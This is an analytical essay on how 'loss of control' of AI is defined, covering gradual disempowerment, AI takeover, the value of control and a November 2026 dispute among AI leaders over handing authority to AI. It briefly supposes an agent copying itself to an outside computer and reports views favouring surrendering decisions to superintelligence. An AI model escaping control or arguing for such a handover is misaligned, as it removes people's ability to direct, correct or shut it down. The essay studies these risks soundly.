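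The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide for companies that must comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control among the systemic risks of advanced models. It defines this as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. People can have some of these abilities without the others. A company that has let anyone download its model can still direct and retrain its own copy, but it can't shut down the copies on other people's computers. The definition leaves open whether humans have lost control when each owner can shut down their own copy but nobody can shut down all of them.

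The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for AI systems that operate outside human control. This definition is similar to the Code's, but the same case can meet one and not the other. Suppose an agent copies itself to an outside computer and runs there for an hour before the company notices and stops it. The agent operated outside human control for that hour, but the company never lost the ability to shut it down and just didn't know it needed to.

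Stix and colleagues (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, complained that nobody had an actionable definition of loss of control, and proposed grading cases by severity and persistence. The false tip in Philadelphia was mild and soon over. An agent that wiped a hospital's records would do severe harm, which might last a day if the hospital had backups and years if it didn't. Stix and colleagues also recommended examining where a system is deployed, what tools it has and what it has permission to do. This advice is practical because a company can change an agent's permissions without first working out the agent's goals.

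All three definitions are about control of the AI system. Chin and colleagues think people want such control mainly for the sake of other things, such as a reliable supply of food. They complain that writers often assume, without explaining how, that people who lose control of AI will lose control of those things too.

### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues therefore define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. The definition excludes travelling faster than light, which nobody can do, and winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably without cheating. It also excludes anything that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

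In this account, the *entity* is whatever sets the goals, and the *system* is whatever the entity uses to achieve them. In the terms used for thermostats, the entity chooses the reference value and the system includes the controller. The two can overlap. When the United States decided to put a man on the moon, its government set the goal and was also part of the system that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers. An AI agent can likewise be part of its user's system and, if it sets its own goals, also an entity.

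An entity in control needs four things, which Chin and colleagues illustrate with a delivery company. The table adapts their example.

| What control requires | In the delivery company | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Managers send parcels by another route when a road closes | They insist on the original plan |
| A working control loop | The company tracks its parcels, decides what to do and instructs drivers | Tracking data arrive a day late |
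| Requisite variety | It has enough trucks and drivers for bad days | An earthquake puts most of the trucks out of action |
| Aligned subgoals | Drivers want to arrive on time because they earn a bonus | A driver steals the load |

The company is an entity whose system includes its trucks, drivers and managers. Each driver is also an entity, with a smaller system of a truck and a route plan. The company sets rules and incentives that make drivers more likely to do what it wants, without steering the trucks itself. Chin and colleagues count this as control, as they did in their reply to Watson and Brezovec. The driver's goals have to fit the company's only where the two overlap. A driver who wants to learn the guitar, or who dislikes the company's plans to expand, can still deliver every parcel.

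When a driver steals a load, the driver has control of at least those parcels and the company does not. When a driver skids off the road, the driver loses control of the truck, but the company may keep control of its deliveries by sending another truck. Chin and colleagues conclude that any claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level.

Incentives can also reward the wrong thing. If the company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the parcel there and keep it. The company's feedback loop then works well, but it controls scans rather than deliveries, just as a thermostat next to an oven responds to the oven's heat rather than the temperature of the room.

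Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will actually do. Suppose the company has 50 trucks that can each deliver 80 parcels a day, or 4,000 in all, and customers send 3,600. It can lose five trucks and still deliver everything. But if a working-hours rule limits each driver to 70 parcels, the whole fleet delivers only 3,500, and 100 parcels are late every day although no truck has broken down. Chin and colleagues read Ashby's law as a requirement on effective variety, because unused capacity doesn't counteract disturbances.

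Variety and alignment often conflict. Drivers who choose their own routes can avoid an accident that the managers haven't heard about, but they can also take two-hour lunches at home. A company that dictated every turn would prevent the long lunches, but it would also keep drivers from avoiding the accident. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whom Chin and colleagues cite, calls this kind of problem a control paradox, because tighter control at one level can mean less control at a higher one.

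### How people can lose control without AI gaining it

Under this definition, people can lose control even if no AI system gains any, for instance when AI makes their surroundings harder to deal with. Courts, for example, have to check evidence that anyone can now forge easily. Suppose a court can check 40 doubtful exhibits a week and usually receives 30. If forgeries raise the number to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year. Every program involved did what its user asked, and its user could have switched it off. The Code of Practice would not classify this as a loss of control, even though the court can no longer reliably decide cases on time.

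AI can also reduce what people are able to do by themselves. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which people worked on fractions or reading passages with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. In the fractions task, these people then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had an assistant. The trials can't show how long the effect lasts. The loss also matters less if the assistant is always available.

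Chin and colleagues apply their definition at three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity. The fractions test concerns individuals. For groups, they discuss the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with a reported average of eleven for human agents. Klarna cut its workforce, service on unusual cases got worse, and the company started hiring people again. Klarna had lost some intrinsic variety but could still notice the problem and change its plans. Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations treat an AI system somewhat like a new employee, with responsibilities that grow in small steps and that managers can take back.

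Humanity has no central management that could take back control, but it has occasionally completed a control loop. Scientists found that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals causing it, and the layer began to recover. Chin and colleagues think humanity's resilience has depended on people and institutions making different mistakes, and they worry about losing that variety. By late 2025, three companies accounted for an estimated 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Suppose each employer wrongly rejects a fifth of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a suitable applicant to five employers has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 5.

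### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a larger loss of this sort, which they call gradual disempowerment. People end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (quoted in Chin and colleagues), even though no AI system has seized power. Economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, that need weakens, and so does the incentive to look after people.

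The loss of control can be relative or absolute. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of wealth a year and people control 60 of them. If AI raises production to 1,000 units and people control 90, they are 50 per cent richer, but their share has fallen from 60 to 9 per cent. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might welcome it at the time. If their 90 units later fall to 30, the loss is absolute too, and people who control so little of the economy may have no good way to reverse it.

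States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison because they depend less on taxpayers. Many are undemocratic, but Norway isn't, so a government that could ignore its citizens won't necessarily do so. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' advice to measure disempowerment, limit AI's influence and strengthen people's influence, preferably early.

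Chin and colleagues' account covers more cases than Kulveit and colleagues', including a single firm that recovers within a year. But Kulveit and colleagues explain more fully why a loss might grow instead of prompting a correction. A state that needs its citizens less has less reason to listen when they complain, so the feedback that could correct the problem weakens as the problem gets worse.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that people might suffer if AI systems did seize power:

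- *domination*, when AI systems have illegitimate power over people
- *incapacitation*, when people can no longer get food and shelter or build good lives
- *disenfranchisement*, when humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation

One form of disempowerment can happen without the others. People could live comfortably with no say in the future, much as some people do under a rich dictatorship. Bales also argues that power over people doesn't always disempower them. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their benefit. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and considers the case for expecting this speculative.

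### The wish machine and the missed train

A hypothetical AI system gives someone whatever they ask for, but nobody can stop or alter it. The person sets goals and reliably achieves them, so they seem to be in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. Chin and colleagues accept that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. The system also differs from the sunrise, because it acts only when the person asks.

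The machine can't grant a wish that it stop, or that it work differently from now on. If the person asks for this and the machine complies, then somebody could steer it after all. If it refuses, it doesn't always meet the person's wishes. The example therefore makes sense only while the person doesn't want to change the machine. Even then, they control their dinners, houses and holidays, but not whether the machine will keep providing them. Bales, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, notes that domination requires only the ability to control someone, whether or not anyone uses it. On that view, the machine might dominate its owner even if it has never refused a request.

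*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who thinks a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, will end up ruling humanity. He would prefer another outcome but thinks this one much better than everyone dying. Such a ruler might give people long and pleasant lives. But if it would give them the same lives whatever they wanted, their goals would make no difference, and by Chin and colleagues' definition they would have no more control than they have over the sunrise. The definition therefore distinguishes a perfect servant from a kind ruler, which seems right, whereas a definition based on the ability to shut the system down would treat them alike.

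Chin and colleagues hold that control requires plausible goals and reliable, but not certain, success. A commuter who catches the train on 190 of 200 working days is in control of getting to work, despite the ten failures. Resetting goals also helps when a plan fails. A tourist stuck in traffic who books a later flight misses the first one but still gets the holiday, while one who refuses to change plans may miss both.

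In their conclusion, though, Chin and colleagues list missed trains and lost elections among society's everyday losses of control. This is consistent if they mean control of one small goal at one moment, but "loss of control" then covers both a missed train and the end of human civilisation, so one still needs something like Stix and colleagues' grades of severity and persistence. An election also shows why it matters whose control is in question. When a governing party loses a fair vote, it loses control of the government because voters have exercised their control over who governs.

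A bigger problem with the definition is that people can remain in control by wanting less. Suppose AI-run agencies now make the decisions about schools, roads and taxes that a town's residents once made. Over the years, the residents learn to want only what the agencies provide. They set attainable goals and achieve them, so they seem to be in control. Similarly, by Dahl's formula, the landlord had no power over staff who had learned to put up with the cold. A better definition would count the goals people could achieve if they chose to, as well as the ones they set. If the residents could once have brought about 60 of 100 possible changes to the town and can now bring about 10, they have lost control even if they get everything they want. Chin and colleagues observe that greater variety widens the range of goals an entity can plausibly set, but their definition doesn't require a wide range.

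### When is more control worse?

Nyholm thinks the value of controlling AI depends on what the control resembles, whereas most writers on the subject assume that more control is better. Controlling an AI system that is plainly a tool is useful because it keeps people safe and gets the task done. Other kinds of control may be good or bad in themselves. For example, many philosophers consider self-control a virtue, while complete control over another person is wrong even when it produces good results.

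Nyholm argues that control over AI is good, perhaps in itself, if people can regard it as a form of self-control. For example, someone who sets up an AI program to block gambling sites on their own phone controls the program to control themselves. If an employer installs the same program and keeps the password, the phone's owner is under the employer's control instead.

Nyholm thinks control looks worse when it resembles mastery of a person. In 2021, Elon Musk presented plans for a humanoid robot that would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to outrun. The robot had no face or personality, so it was easy to think of it as a tool. Nyholm contrasts it with Erica, a robot that looks like a real woman. Even if Erica is not a person, he argues, wanting complete control over something so humanlike may represent something bad, or at least be "in poor taste".

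One could object that a puppeteer has complete control over a humanlike figure and nobody minds. Nyholm could reply that a puppet doesn't seem to have a will for the puppeteer to overrule. Behaviour would then matter more than appearance, and his worry would extend to a chatbot that has no body but talks as if it had wishes of its own. If people need firm control of a machine for safety, its makers can avoid the problem by making it less like a person.

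Vacek (2023) replied to Nyholm that people should want limited but considerable control over AI. This partly resolves the difficulty, because people rarely need complete control of anything. Parents have considerable control over a small child, and a captain over a ship's crew, without anyone thinking it wrong. But the reply works less well for a machine that resembles an adult. An employer who could pause an employee at will, or edit the employee's preferences, would have too much control even if the employee chose everything else.

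Control of AI can also be bad because of who has it. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a society losing democratic control, and that a group of people might use AI systems to take power from everyone else. A dictator with an obedient AI system could direct it, modify it and shut it down, so there would be no loss of control by the Code of Practice's definition. Chin and colleagues describe the same conflict within a democracy, where voters deter a government from some actions by threatening to remove it, but the government can use AI to restrict what voters are able to do.

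In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objects to the idea that the only safe path is to concentrate power over AI in a few institutions. He thinks safety depends on a balance of power in which everyone can use superintelligence. This would make a single tyrant less likely, but it would also mean many more people could misuse the technology, much of which Meta would presumably supply.

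### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about who should have control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources said some employees believed people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it is reasonable for people to drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers.

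Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that he did not believe in surrendering human free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposed, from letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view of such tasks was mixed. He accepted that society might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems and slow some uses so that people could adapt to losing jobs.

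Mills had listed earlier remarks that seemed to go further. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he had suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address these remarks. The first fits his distinction if he meant things like driving. The second fits less well, since much of what governments do is decide who gets what. But he presented it as one possibility and added that the AI systems' judgements could derive from human values. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

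*Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes a post that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Wang rejected a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a week earlier that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". But Wang was mainly worried that people might be unable to keep control. He found it hard to imagine them controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors, or a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as they are.

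On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

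EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* separates three issues: whether people choose to keep authority, whether they are able to use it, and where the boundary lies between a delegated task and political power. This helps explain why the speakers could all support human control while meaning different things by it.

| Speaker | What people should keep | Sense of control |
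|---|---|---|
| Altman | The choice of where society is going | Setting goals |
| Wang | The ability to steer AI that is improving quickly | Control of the system, so that people can still achieve their goals |
| Amodei | Democratic authority, even if AI carries out whole tasks | The legitimate right to set goals |
| Burnham | Human control of AI under international rules | Control of the system, through oversight |

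These positions overlap. Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that autonomous systems could make decisions people no longer understood or controlled, which is closer to Wang's worry. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. Amodei has commercial interests too, but his accusation is fair to the extent that nobody in the dispute proposed to stop automating work. Aguirre's arguments apply mostly to Wang's concern, because deciding to keep authority achieves little if people can't exercise it.

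The call for "humans" to keep control also doesn't specify which humans should have it. EconoTimes reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus supported democratic oversight but said ordinary people have little say in which potentially dangerous products companies release. If every AI system obeyed its developer perfectly, that would resolve Wang's worry but not Marcus's concern about how little say the public has.

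Amodei's distinction is hardest to apply to decisions that are partly tasks and partly politics. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to decide which patient gets the next intensive-care bed. If elected politicians set the priorities and the system applies them, it is carrying out a task. But if it works out its own priorities from past cases, it is setting a goal that people may never have discussed. One could check which it is doing by changing the official priorities and seeing whether different patients get the beds.

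Even a system that passes this check can contribute to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose hospitals, benefit offices and schools each delegate such decisions for good reasons, and the staff who used to make them retire. Politicians can still change the priorities, but fewer people can tell them whether the new ones are working. No one has voted to give up authority, and every system can still be switched off, but hospitals would have to close if they switched off theirs.
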